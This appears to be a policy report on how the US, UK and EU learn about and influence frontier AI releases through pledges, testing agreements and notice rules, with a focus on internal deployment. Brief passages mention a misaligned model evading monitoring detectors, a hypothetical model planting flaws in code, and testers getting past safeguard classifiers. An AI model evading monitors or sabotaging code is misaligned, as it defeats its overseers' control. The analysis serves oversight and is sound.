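# How governments learn about and influence frontier AI releases without licensing

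## Licences and what governments use in their place

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at least as capable as the most advanced models of its time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom requires these companies to get a licence before releasing one, but officials in both countries still learn about many releases in advance and sometimes influence them. They rely on company pledges, testing agreements, private briefings and reporting laws, and occasionally on powers created for other purposes, such as export control.

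### How a licence works

A licence is a legal rule that forbids a release until an authority has given permission. For example, under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, nobody may introduce a new drug into interstate commerce unless an approval for it is in effect. The manufacturer applies to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who acts through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The application must contain full reports of the investigations into whether the drug is safe and whether it works, along with its composition, the manufacturing methods, the proposed label and any samples the Secretary asks for. Within 180 days, or longer if both sides agree, the Secretary must either approve the application or offer the applicant a hearing. The applicant has 30 days to request the hearing, which must normally begin within 90 days after that period ends.

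This law bans drugs by default, so a slow or undecided agency keeps a drug off the market by doing nothing. The manufacturer has to produce the evidence. But the statute also constrains the agency by setting a deadline and listing the grounds for refusal. It lets the two sides agree in writing on a clinical trial's design and size before the trial starts. After testing begins, the agency can depart from that agreement only with the manufacturer's written consent or if a substantial new scientific issue arises. No comparable statute holds American or British government testers to a timetable or a standard of proof when a developer voluntarily gives them an AI model.

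In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine how schemes of this type, which they call approval regulation, could apply to AI. They use aviation and nuclear power as further examples. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and, separately, the manufacture of copies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires one permit to build a reactor and a further licence to operate it. For AI, Mark and Scher consider requiring approval for training a model, publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and offering access through an API, which lets customers' software use the model on the developer's servers. They expect such a scheme to survive a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. They also conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law to give an agency this power, and that administrative procedure may be too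 slow to keep up with AI development.

If they are right about Congress, a president could not create licensing by executive order. In any case, President Trump's Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

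Opponents of licensing worry mostly about the leverage it gives governments. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, argues that a government able to block a company's sales can extract concessions, and that a condition about cyber weapons today could become a condition about political content under a later administration. Loesel would have developers share new models voluntarily with CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, a few weeks before release. The argument is serious, but it also applies to Loesel's own proposal. The leverage comes from the company's dependence on government goodwill, and a voluntary process that no company dares to decline creates the same dependence without the deadlines and hearings of the drug law.

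China comes closer to licensing AI services. Providers of public generative AI services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete "filing" with the national office of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. An application that only calls an already filed model needs just "registration" with a local office. Both must display the model's name and number to users. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November, reports 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications by 31 October. The totals at the end of February were 796 and 481, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. Loesel contends that regulators turned the registry into a licensing regime when they began to withhold approval until a model's safety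 and ideology satisfied them. The notice gives no figure for refusals, so it doesn't show how hard it is to get approval.

### Four positions short of a licence

Approval power is the legal ability to forbid a release or set conditions on it. Advisory power is the ability to examine a model and comment on it, while the developer decides whether to release it. A government without approval power can still hold any of four positions, and often holds several at once.

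*The developer tells the government.* It may report that a model exists, when it plans to release it, or what its own tests found. Reporting laws require some of these disclosures. An order by President Biden also required frontier developers to share safety test results, until President Trump rescinded it within hours of taking office in January 2025. The developer decides on the release. Officials gain time to prepare, for instance by warning the operators of vulnerable computer systems, but they know only what the developer measured and passed on.

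*The government may test.* Officials collect their own evidence. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards so evaluators can measure what a model can do when it does not refuse. The developer still decides whether to release the model. Where testing is voluntary, it also decides whether testers get access to the model, and to which version.

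*The government may advise.* Officials tell the developer what they found and what they would do about it. They might report that a safeguard fails against a certain kind of attack, or recommend a delay while software companies repair the flaws that the model can exploit. The developer may ignore the advice. The advice's influence depends largely on the evidence behind it. A company that releases a model despite a specific written warning also risks its reputation if the warning proves correct.

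*The government may ask for changes.* It might request a later release date, a smaller group of first users or a stronger filter. The developer still has the legal right to decide, but its freedom in practice depends on what else the government can do to it, since the same government buys software, controls exports and opens investigations. Lawyers call this kind of informal pressure, backed by the possible use of other powers, jawboning. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reported that the Commerce Department used one such power in June 2026, when it temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting Anthropic. A developer that later receives a request from the department has reason to take those restrictions into account.

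Critics call a voluntary process "de facto licensing" when developers dare not decline it, so that release depends on the government's consent. Judging whether a process has reached that point requires looking beyond the text of the agreement to what happened when a developer refused, or what the developer had good reason to expect would happen if it did. If developers can refuse without consequences, the government has only advisory power.

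### The three public bodies

CAISI, a centre within NIST, makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It had its present name, CAISSI, by October 2026, when FedScoop published *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Here, "CAISI" means the centre under all three names.

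The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that studies the risks of advanced AI in order to inform governments. The British government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and announced the new name in February 2025, as GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* reported.

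The EU AI Office is the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. It was created by a Commission decision of 24 January 2024 (OECD, *EU AI Office*, 2026). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able, through the Office, to demand documents from model providers, obtain access to models for evaluation and require corrective measures (law firm WSGR, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

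CAISI and UK AISI therefore hold advisory power. The EU AI Office fits none of the four positions, because it can compel a provider to cooperate, but European law does not require a permit before a general-purpose model is released. American car safety is roughly similar, in that manufacturers certify their own vehicles while a federal agency sets binding standards and runs crash tests.

Stronger legal powers do not bring more resources. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The European Commission has the strongest legal powers, and 40 people in its AI Office work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A Pour Demain study cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recommended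 that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### The stages of a release

What a government can achieve also depends on when it acts. A model goes through several stages before public release, and mistakes are easier to correct at some stages than at others.

The developer first trains the model by adjusting its weights, the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it responds to any input. The developer can halt a training run or delete its result, and little outside the company will have changed as long as nobody has stolen or used the weights.

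In internal deployment, the company's staff and its own automated systems use the model, often before anyone outside has access. The developer can switch the model off at this stage too, but it cannot undo everything the model did while running, such as adding code to the company's products or connecting to outside computers. Officials have begun to treat this as a separate risk. Companies that signed a White House accord in September 2026 agreed to announce controls to ensure that models do not access digital systems "in unexpected ways" (CNA, 2026). A licence modelled on the drug law would miss most of this, because that law applies when a product enters commerce. Of the gates that Mark and Scher discuss, only the one at training comes before internal use.

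A limited preview opens the model to selected outside users, known as trusted partners, such as companies that maintain widely used software. The developer knows who they are and can end their access, but they keep whatever they learned from the model. Executive Order 14409 offers the government up to 30 days of access before the preview begins.

General release makes the model available to any customer or member of the public. If it runs on the developer's servers, the developer can still add a filter, restrict an account or withdraw the model altogether, so official advice can be useful even after release. Withdrawal would disrupt customers, who will have built products on the model by then, and it would not recover harmful material that users have already obtained.

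When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, run it on their own hardware, remove its safeguards and pass on copies. The developer can later publish a safer version but cannot recall the old one. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on 16 June 2026, and NIST lists a CAISI assessment of it. Such an assessment can help American users and defenders understand the model, but it does not remove copies from circulation.

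Not every model goes through all these stages, and a developer may skip the preview or go straight to publishing the weights. "Pre-deployment testing" commonly means examination by an outside body before general release, but by then the model may already have been in use inside the company, or by its partners, for some time. An official who wants to influence internal deployment therefore has to ask for access earlier than the term suggests.

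### Chronology, July 2023 to December 2026

Neither the US nor the UK government introduced a licence for frontier models in the almost three and a half years between the first company pledges at the White House and the most recent meeting there.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Leading AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House | ABC News |
| November 2023 | The United Kingdom sets up the AI Safety Institute, now UK AISI | GovInsider |
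| 24 January 2024 | The European Commission establishes the EU AI Office | *EU AI Office* |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump rescinds the Biden order on sharing safety test results | Loesel |
| 5 May 2026 | CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | NIST |
| 2 June 2026 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Federal Register |
| June 2026 | The Commerce Department temporarily imposes export restrictions affecting Anthropic | Financial Express |
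| 2 August 2026 | The EU AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models take effect | WSGR |
| 29 September 2026 | Leading AI companies sign a voluntary safety accord at the White House | ABC News |
| 3 December 2026 | Administration officials and accord signatories set dates for some of the promised controls | CNA |

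## What a government needs to know before a release, and when

Before officials can test a model or warn anyone about it, they have to know that it exists and what the developer plans to do with it. The system card, in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards, can come out too late for this. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became available on 14 May 2024 but had no system card until 8 August. Officials therefore have to ask the developer directly for a deployment plan, which says how and when users will get access to the model.

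### The contents of a deployment plan

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what developers could report to governments: current and upcoming training runs, intended applications, the results of safety evaluations, dangerous capabilities, incidents, safeguards and security standards. The list omits the release date, which officials need to schedule tests, and the conditions under which the developer would withdraw the model, which they need to prepare for an emergency. A deployment plan should include both along with the listed items.

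| Item | What the developer states | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Planned start of internal use, partner access and general release | When to begin testing, and which staff to keep free |
| First users | Names or types of trusted partners, and their countries | Whether to suggest other partners, such as companies that could repair flaws the model can exploit |
| Form of access | App, API or downloadable weights | How much to settle before release, since nobody can recall published weights |
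| Measured capabilities | Test results, the version tested and the effort made to bring out its abilities | Which tests to repeat, and which specialists to call in |
| Safeguards | Refusal training, filters, monitoring and the results of attempts to defeat them | Whether to recommend a stronger filter or a smaller first group |
| Security of the weights | Who can copy them, and what protects them from theft | Whether to offer help from the security agencies |
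| Internal use | Starting date, tasks, permissions and number of staff | Whether to ask for access before the limited preview |
| Conditions for withdrawal | What would lead the developer to restrict the model, who decides and how fast | Whom to call after release, and what evidence to bring |

These items can go to different offices, since an office gains little from a biological evaluation if it has no specialists who can read it. Kolt and colleagues suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might be better recipients for information in their fields. They also want any recipient to be able to keep the information secure, understand it and act on it impartially.

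### Three triggers for notice

Officials also need a rule for when the plan should arrive, with a deadline set by a trigger, an event the developer can recognise. Proposals mostly use the amount of training computation, a capability the developer has measured, or the planned release date.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) defends it as a stand-in for capability, because developers often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it. President Biden's order on reporting safety test results, since rescinded, set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on genetic sequence data.

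A fixed compute threshold goes out of date quickly. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ a year from now at the slower rate and 1.7 × 10²⁴ at the faster one, so a threshold of 10²⁶ would miss it in either case. Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each answer, which a count of training operations leaves out. Distributed training spreads a run over several smaller sites. Developers would still have to report the run, because the total number of operations counts towards the threshold, but if one failed to do so, officials who watch only large data centres might not notice.

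Pistillo and Stix prefer to base reporting on measured capability. They would break each dangerous ability down into the weaker abilities that lead up to it, and developers would report each of these to an institute such as CAISI or UK AISI when an internal evaluation first detected it. The EU AI Act already has a broadly similar rule, which requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the Act's test for high-impact capabilities, or after the provider learns that it will.

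This trigger works only if the developer looks for the ability early enough and hard enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt that all developers will. It scored the published safety policies of twelve developers. Seven scored 10% or less for their commitments on how often to test, and five scored zero for showing that their evaluators would try as hard as a real attacker to bring out a model's abilities. Nine scored zero for commitments to search for previously unknown risks.

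A planned release date is the simplest trigger to administer because officials can count back from the developer's launch calendar. But it misses any model the developer never intends to release. It gives less warning than promised if the developer brings the launch forward, and none if someone steals the weights. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found the same weakness in a bill before Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, under which enforcement applies only when a developer releases a system outside the company.

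Because each trigger misses different models, officials do best to ask for notice when the first one is met. A model would then go unreported only if it took little compute, showed nothing alarming in the developer's own tests and stayed inside the company. Officials would receive some notices about harmless models, which is acceptable as long as the first notice is short.

### Use inside the company

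Internal deployment is the largest gap in what governments know. When a company sells a model, users report faults, researchers examine it, journalists write about it and competitors study it. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use produces none of these signals. Officials cannot independently find out which systems a company is running, what those systems can do or what the company lets them access, so they don't know enough to ask the company useful questions.

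The internal version may also be riskier than the one customers eventually receive. Staff often work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. They may also let a model change the company's code, start training runs or direct other AI systems on the developer's own servers, which an ordinary customer's chatbot cannot do. Tests of the public version therefore reveal little about the risks of the internal one. The internal system also changes more often, because customers want stable versions and a developer tends to update its public products in steps, while staff can continuously retrain an internal system and change what it is connected to. An evaluation can therefore go out of date without any launch or announcement to prompt a new one.

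Companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's statements that its staff used Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of the model's development, after a 24-hour period for stress-testing its alignment. The testing period was a real precaution, but a government team told at the start of it could have done very little in 24 hours.

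The law covers this period only in part. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the European act applies to internal deployment at all, while California and New York have provided for confidential quarterly summaries of the risks. The gap in coverage may widen. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that economic and strategic incentives may lead companies to keep more systems entirely to themselves. A company may earn more by using a model to speed up its own research than by selling access to it, and if it never releases the model, deadlines tied to release never take effect.

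### What developers could disclose about internal use

Charnock and colleagues set out four categories of information that a developer might disclose. They count a model as internally deployed if it does "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes the developer's research, development or core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. The usual, narrower definition covers only models that nobody outside the company can use, which would let a company avoid reporting on its research system by selling access to it.

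*Capabilities.* The developer would explain how its internal models relate to its public ones and where their abilities differ sharply, for instance in cyberattacks. It would report their scores on a few benchmarks relevant to automating AI research, and what share of the computing power it uses to run models goes to internal ones. These answers could reveal its research strategy, including a new training run long before release. Competitors who learned that a company had moved computing power into internal research might speed up their own research. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the developer tell regulators first and publish later, or publish only rough figures.

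*Usage.* These questions cover the tasks that models do, how long they run without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. Answers could reveal valuable working methods, and could also attract criticism if they showed that models worked with little supervision. High-level public summaries help protect the working methods. As Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, a regulator could still object to what it reads in the confidential version, but officials are unlikely to want to prevent that.

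*Safety mitigations.* The developer would describe its monitoring, logging and human approval processes, explain how it had tried to defeat them, and report its models' scores on tests for misaligned behaviour. A detailed account of a monitoring system could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, to evade it. The paper therefore says that a company can usually safely publish the methods that shape a model's behaviour in training, but should show the detectors that catch violations only to trusted outsiders. Outside testing can expose weaknesses, as when David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

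*Governance.* This category covers prohibited uses, who has access, which model behaviours the company watches for, what it plans to do about them and how often it reviews its rules. The paper lists two dangers of reporting this information, besides embarrassment. A company may stop looking for failings it would have to report, and a company with weak rules may defend them by pointing to a competitor's weaker ones.

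For developers unwilling to answer everything, Charnock and colleagues would give priority to four questions:

- What concerning behaviours does the company monitor, and how would it respond?
- How do the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones?
- What safety mitigations are in place?
- What proportion of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and by what methods?

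They propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of internal models changes significantly.

These questions help in judging how carefully a company runs its models, but they are less useful for planning tests. The authors considered asking how long each internal deployment had been running but gave that question lower priority. An official would want to give it higher priority, because the starting date shows how much has already happened and the company can easily supply it. The 90-day interval is also long enough for a model to go from training to general release between two reports, in which case an earlier report depends on the developer deciding that the change was "significant".

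Checking the answers is harder. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders may be unable to verify a report, though they think developers have little incentive to mislead, since a written record can later count against them. But the record deters them only if someone can find out the truth, and internal use leaves outsiders little evidence. Direct access is more convincing. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2026 risk report for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

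### The case for notice before training

If companies can start using a model internally almost as soon as training ends, notice is of little use unless it comes before then. Belfield proposes that companies notify the government before they start a frontier training run. As risks grew, companies would also submit an assessment of the model's expected capabilities, their security measures and their testing plans. Belfield's last step, approval by a regulator before training, would be a licence, but the notice requirement doesn't depend on it.

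Barnett also argues for acting early, because a dangerous model is harder to contain if officials first hear of it after training. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it afterwards can take only a few in a single cluster. Nobody can reliably verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a trained model, because ordinary training already produces many.

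Before a model has been trained, nobody knows what it will be able to do, as Barnett also says. A notice this early can give the training run's scale, purpose and expected end date. That is too little to judge whether the model will be dangerous, but it is enough for a testing centre to reserve staff and computers and to settle the terms of access.

One objection to giving governments notice is the burden on companies. Belfield considers the extra burden small because companies already assess risks when they plan a large training run, and because only a few companies can carry one out, once or twice a year. This 2024 argument fits separate, occasional runs better than the continuous retraining that Kwon and Casper describe, where someone has to decide which round of training produces a new model. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the burden of reporting on internal models to fall at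 the start, when a company draws up its inventory, but they did not analyse the time or staff required. The claim that giving notice is a small burden is therefore plausible but untested.

Companies have a stronger objection about secrecy, since a competitor would benefit from knowing when a rival's next model was due. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) reports that fear of leaked intellectual property and doubts about antitrust law had hindered companies from sharing evaluation results with one another. Kolt and colleagues propose sending details of training runs only to governments. Other developers would receive only information about risks and safeguards, and only if they shared such information themselves.

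That protects companies from each other but not from government leaks. Pistillo and Stix propose that the institutes tighten their security as a model's abilities approach a dangerous level, and classify the information if necessary. Officials can also reduce the risk by asking for less information. Before training, they need only a date, an approximate scale and the name of a contact. They can wait to ask about the model's architecture and training data until a particular test requires those details.

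### What companies' safety frameworks promise

Some developers have already said publicly, in their safety frameworks, what they will tell governments. These frameworks are company policies for finding and controlling severe risks. Stelling and colleagues examined twelve that came after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, and one of their 65 criteria was whether the company shares information with industry peers and government bodies.

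| Score for sharing with peers and governments | Developers |
|---|---|
| 90% | Anthropic, G42 |
| 75% | Amazon |
| 50% | Google DeepMind, Nvidia |
| 25% | Meta, xAI, Cohere |
| 10% | OpenAI, Microsoft, Naver |
| 0% | Magic |

The low scores come partly from wording. Stelling and colleagues found that poorly scoring companies used terms such as "may" and "aim to", or mentioned outside bodies only as sources of advice. xAI's February 2025 framework said what the company "would" do and promised to notify law enforcement "immediately". The August version changed this to "we may notify", which lets the company stay silent without breaking its word. Google DeepMind listed the kinds of information it aimed to share, but it did not commit to sharing them and described the recipients only as "appropriate government authorities".

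Anthropic made a firmer promise, to notify a relevant US government entity "if a model requires stronger protections than the ASL-2 Standard", the second level on its own scale of safeguards. Anthropic has since revised its policy, so officials should check the current text before relying on that sentence. Even this promise depended on a measured threshold, so Anthropic could have kept it without telling anyone when it planned to release the model.

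A high score also does not guarantee that the US or UK government will receive any information. G42, an Emirati company, promised its more detailed information to the UAE government, and Amazon earned part of its score for sharing threat information with other companies.

The study assessed documents, not conduct, so a company with a low score may still cooperate. OpenAI scored 10% and Anthropic 90%, yet Charnock and colleagues report that both gave UK AISI and CAISI access to non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that detect harmful use. Government testers found ways around the classifiers, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. Officials can evidently get more access than a framework promises, but they can't count on it when planning next year's work.

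### An invented release calendar

The right length of notice came into dispute under Executive Order 14409, and an invented example shows how much it matters which event officials count from. Suppose a developer finishes training a model on day 0. Its staff start using the model on day 5, trusted partners on day 60 and the public on day 90. Government testers can start on the day they receive notice, but no earlier than day 0.

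| Notice before first outside access | Day of notice | Testing days before partner access | Testing days before general release | Internal use before the notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Day −30 | 60 | 90 | None; training is still under way |
| 30 days | Day 30 | 30 | 60 | 25 days |
| 0 days | Day 60 | 0 | 30 | 55 days |

Ninety days' notice gives officials only 60 days with the finished model before partners receive it, because training is still under way for the first 30. Officials can use those first 30 days to agree terms, set up secure computers and try out their tests on checkpoints, the intermediate versions a developer saves during training. If this preparation takes ten days, it doesn't reduce their testing time. With 30 days' notice, it cuts testing before partner access from 30 days to 20. With no advance notice, testers start on day 70, ten days after partners receive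 the model and 20 days before general release.

By day 30, the developer's staff may have used the model to write code for the company's systems, produce training data for its successor or evaluate other models. If testers discover on day 40 that the model plants flaws in code, the developer has to search through 35 days of its work, and postponing the public release would not fix the code it has already written.

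A capability trigger would help a little. Suppose the developer measures a dangerous ability on day 10 and takes the full two weeks that the European rule allows. The notice arrives on day 24, when the model has been in internal use for 19 days, and the partners get access 36 days later.

Even the longest notice in the table leaves only five days to test the finished model before staff begin using it. To give testers 30 days, the developer would have to leave the model idle until day 30, which a company racing its competitors will resist. Asking to test checkpoints is more realistic, although the finished model may be more capable than any of them.

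An official concerned about internal use should therefore count back from first internal use on day 5. Thirty days' notice would arrive on day −25, only five days later than 90 days' notice before outside access. Notice before internal use would also cover a model that the company never releases.

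## Pledges, testing agreements and informal briefings

Officials who cannot demand a company's deployment plan need the company to share it voluntarily. They can rely on a public pledge, which covers the company's future models in general terms, or sign a testing agreement, which specifies what the company will give a particular agency. They can also ask for a briefing about a particular model. A briefing is the most specific of the three, but it doesn't commit the company to anything afterward.

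### The White House and Seoul pledges

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have employees and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, to protect unreleased model weights and to publish reports on their models' capabilities and safety. They also promised to share information with governments and each other about dangerous capabilities and attempts to defeat safeguards.

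The scope of the commitments changed between the July and September signings, as Wang, Huang and colleagues explain in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The July version applied to models more powerful overall than every model then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The September version applied to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model. Under the July wording, a company catching up with its rivals could release a model much stronger than its last one without the commitments applying. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues, and President Trump did not undo them when he rescinded Biden's executive order on AI.

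Wang and colleagues checked whether the 16 companies had kept the eight commitments. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording, and looked for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest. A company got a point only if its own published documents showed it had done what it promised, so leaks and press reports didn't count.

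The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%), and Apple came last with 13.3%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 44.6% for those that signed in September. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights. On sharing information, nearly all the companies did better at joining forums than at talking to governments:

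| Question | Companies with a point, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum or mechanism for sharing information | 16 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Shares information with governments | 2 |

The two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, earned the point by signing memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. Wang and colleagues wanted evidence that officials received non-public information, so selling AI to agencies, testifying to Congress or answering an investigation was not enough. This standard is sensible, but it gave credit for signing a document that permits access, and outsiders could not check how much access officials then received.

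A score of zero is also hard to interpret, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence. Google got no point for sharing with governments, although Fortune (2025) reported that it had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute for evaluation. The scores therefore measure what the public can verify, and some companies may have done more than their scores show. Wang and colleagues put much of the blame on the White House, which created no mechanism to monitor the commitments. They recommend that companies report publicly on what they have done about each part of a pledge, for example six months after making it.

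A more basic problem for officials who need advance notice is that none of the 30 questions on the 2023 commitments is about a release date, so a company could have scored 100% and still launched a model without warning anyone.

In May 2024, Google, OpenAI and other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. According to TIME, they pledged to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risk assessments, and to explain whether and how outsiders such as government institutes had taken part in testing. Within a year, one signatory was in a dispute about what the pledge meant.

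### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and within days offered it to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. Twenty-two days after the release, it published a model card, its usual document for safety results, with only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April, it added a 17-page document with detailed results, reporting "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. Google said that outside testers had taken part but did not name them.

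Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, had said in early April that the release was "experimental". She said Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish a model card when it launched the production version. This explanation depended on not counting a product as released even though anyone could use it.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. They asked the company to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, to publish safety evaluations on a fixed timetable, and to name the government agencies and other outsiders that had tested each model, with dates, as Nolan reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025). PauseAI said the release violated the Seoul commitments, though its *Google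 DeepMind's Broken Promises* acknowledged that these were voluntary.

Google DeepMind replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that its models "undergo rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI". The company also told TIME that UK AISI received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the March release. The reply was accurate, but most readers would have taken it to mean that UK AISI tested the model before release.

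Giving government institutes the model only after release did not clearly breach the Seoul commitments. As TIME and Nolan describe them, the commitments required Google to disclose whether the institutes were involved in testing, but not to give them the model before release. Google's silence about their involvement is harder to defend, because Fortune had asked in April whether the British or American institute had tested the model, and Google's statement did not answer.

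Other developers avoided their pledges in different ways. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". xAI released Grok 4 in July and had published no safety report for it by the end of August. To be useful, a pledge has to define both "release" and the models it covers, because otherwise the company can decide both after the fact. UK AISI at least knew when it had received Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the pledge gave it no way to insist on receiving the model earlier.

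### The American and British testing agreements

On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced memoranda of understanding (MOUs) with OpenAI and Anthropic. FedScoop noted that these went further than the 2023 White House commitments by allowing the government to review models. On 5 May 2026, the centre, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) said both partnerships were continuing under "updated MOUs". Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counts these five companies as all the major American frontier developers, although they do not include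 Meta, which made the 2023 commitments.

The full text of these agreements does not appear to be public, so outsiders must rely on the announcements. On 11 May, six days after the second announcement, the Commerce Department's page about the new agreements was gone, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The link first gave an error message and later redirected to CAISI's site. The removal doesn't show that anyone had changed or cancelled an agreement.

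Britain's July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI is public, but it mostly covers other subjects, including the use of AI in public services and investment in infrastructure. On security, the UK government and OpenAI agreed that they "may" expand OpenAI's existing partnership with UK AISI, for instance through a new programme for sharing technical information. The two sides made what OpenAI calls "non-binding commitments to explore" such steps. The passage does not give the terms of the existing partnership, so an official elsewhere who wanted to copy the British arrangement would learn little from it.

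### What the agreements cover

*Timing of access.* Under the 2024 memoranda, the institute was to receive major new models "prior to and following their public release", according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The 2026 announcement also covers evaluation before and after public release. Neither announcement gives a number of days or mentions internal deployment or limited previews. In the invented release calendar above, a developer could satisfy the published wording by handing over the model on day 89, the day before general release. By then, staff would have been using the model for 84 days and trusted partners for 29. The unpublished text may set an earlier date.

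*Model versions.* The 2024 announcement does not define "major new models" or say who decides whether a model is major. OpenAI's argument about GPT-4.1 shows why this matters. NIST says developers "frequently" provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, but they may not be required to. Testers also need the version that customers will get, to check whether its safeguards work. If the developer keeps training the model after handing it over, the results may not apply to the released model. A good agreement would identify each version and require the developer to report later changes.

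The 2026 agreements allow testing in classified environments. Evaluators from across the government can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts that CAISI convenes. Classified testing lets evaluators compare a model's answers with secret information that the developer's staff do not have, for instance about weapons. But they may be unable to tell the developer exactly what the model got right. The announcement does not specify how many of the developer's staff need security clearances, or whether a copy of the weights must leave the company's servers.

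NIST wrote that the testing agreements "support information-sharing" but did not specify what testers may pass to other agencies, Congress or foreign governments. In 2024, the American institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart on feedback to OpenAI and Anthropic. It is not publicly known whether a developer can object to such sharing.

*Use of results.* CAISI gives developers feedback, and the announcement describes the improvements that follow as voluntary, so the results are advice in the sense used above. It is unclear whether a developer has to answer a finding in writing, whether CAISI may publish a finding over the developer's objection, or whether another part of the government may use test results to justify an export restriction or the loss of a contract. A developer has less reason to hand over a version without safeguards if the results might later support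 a case against the developer.

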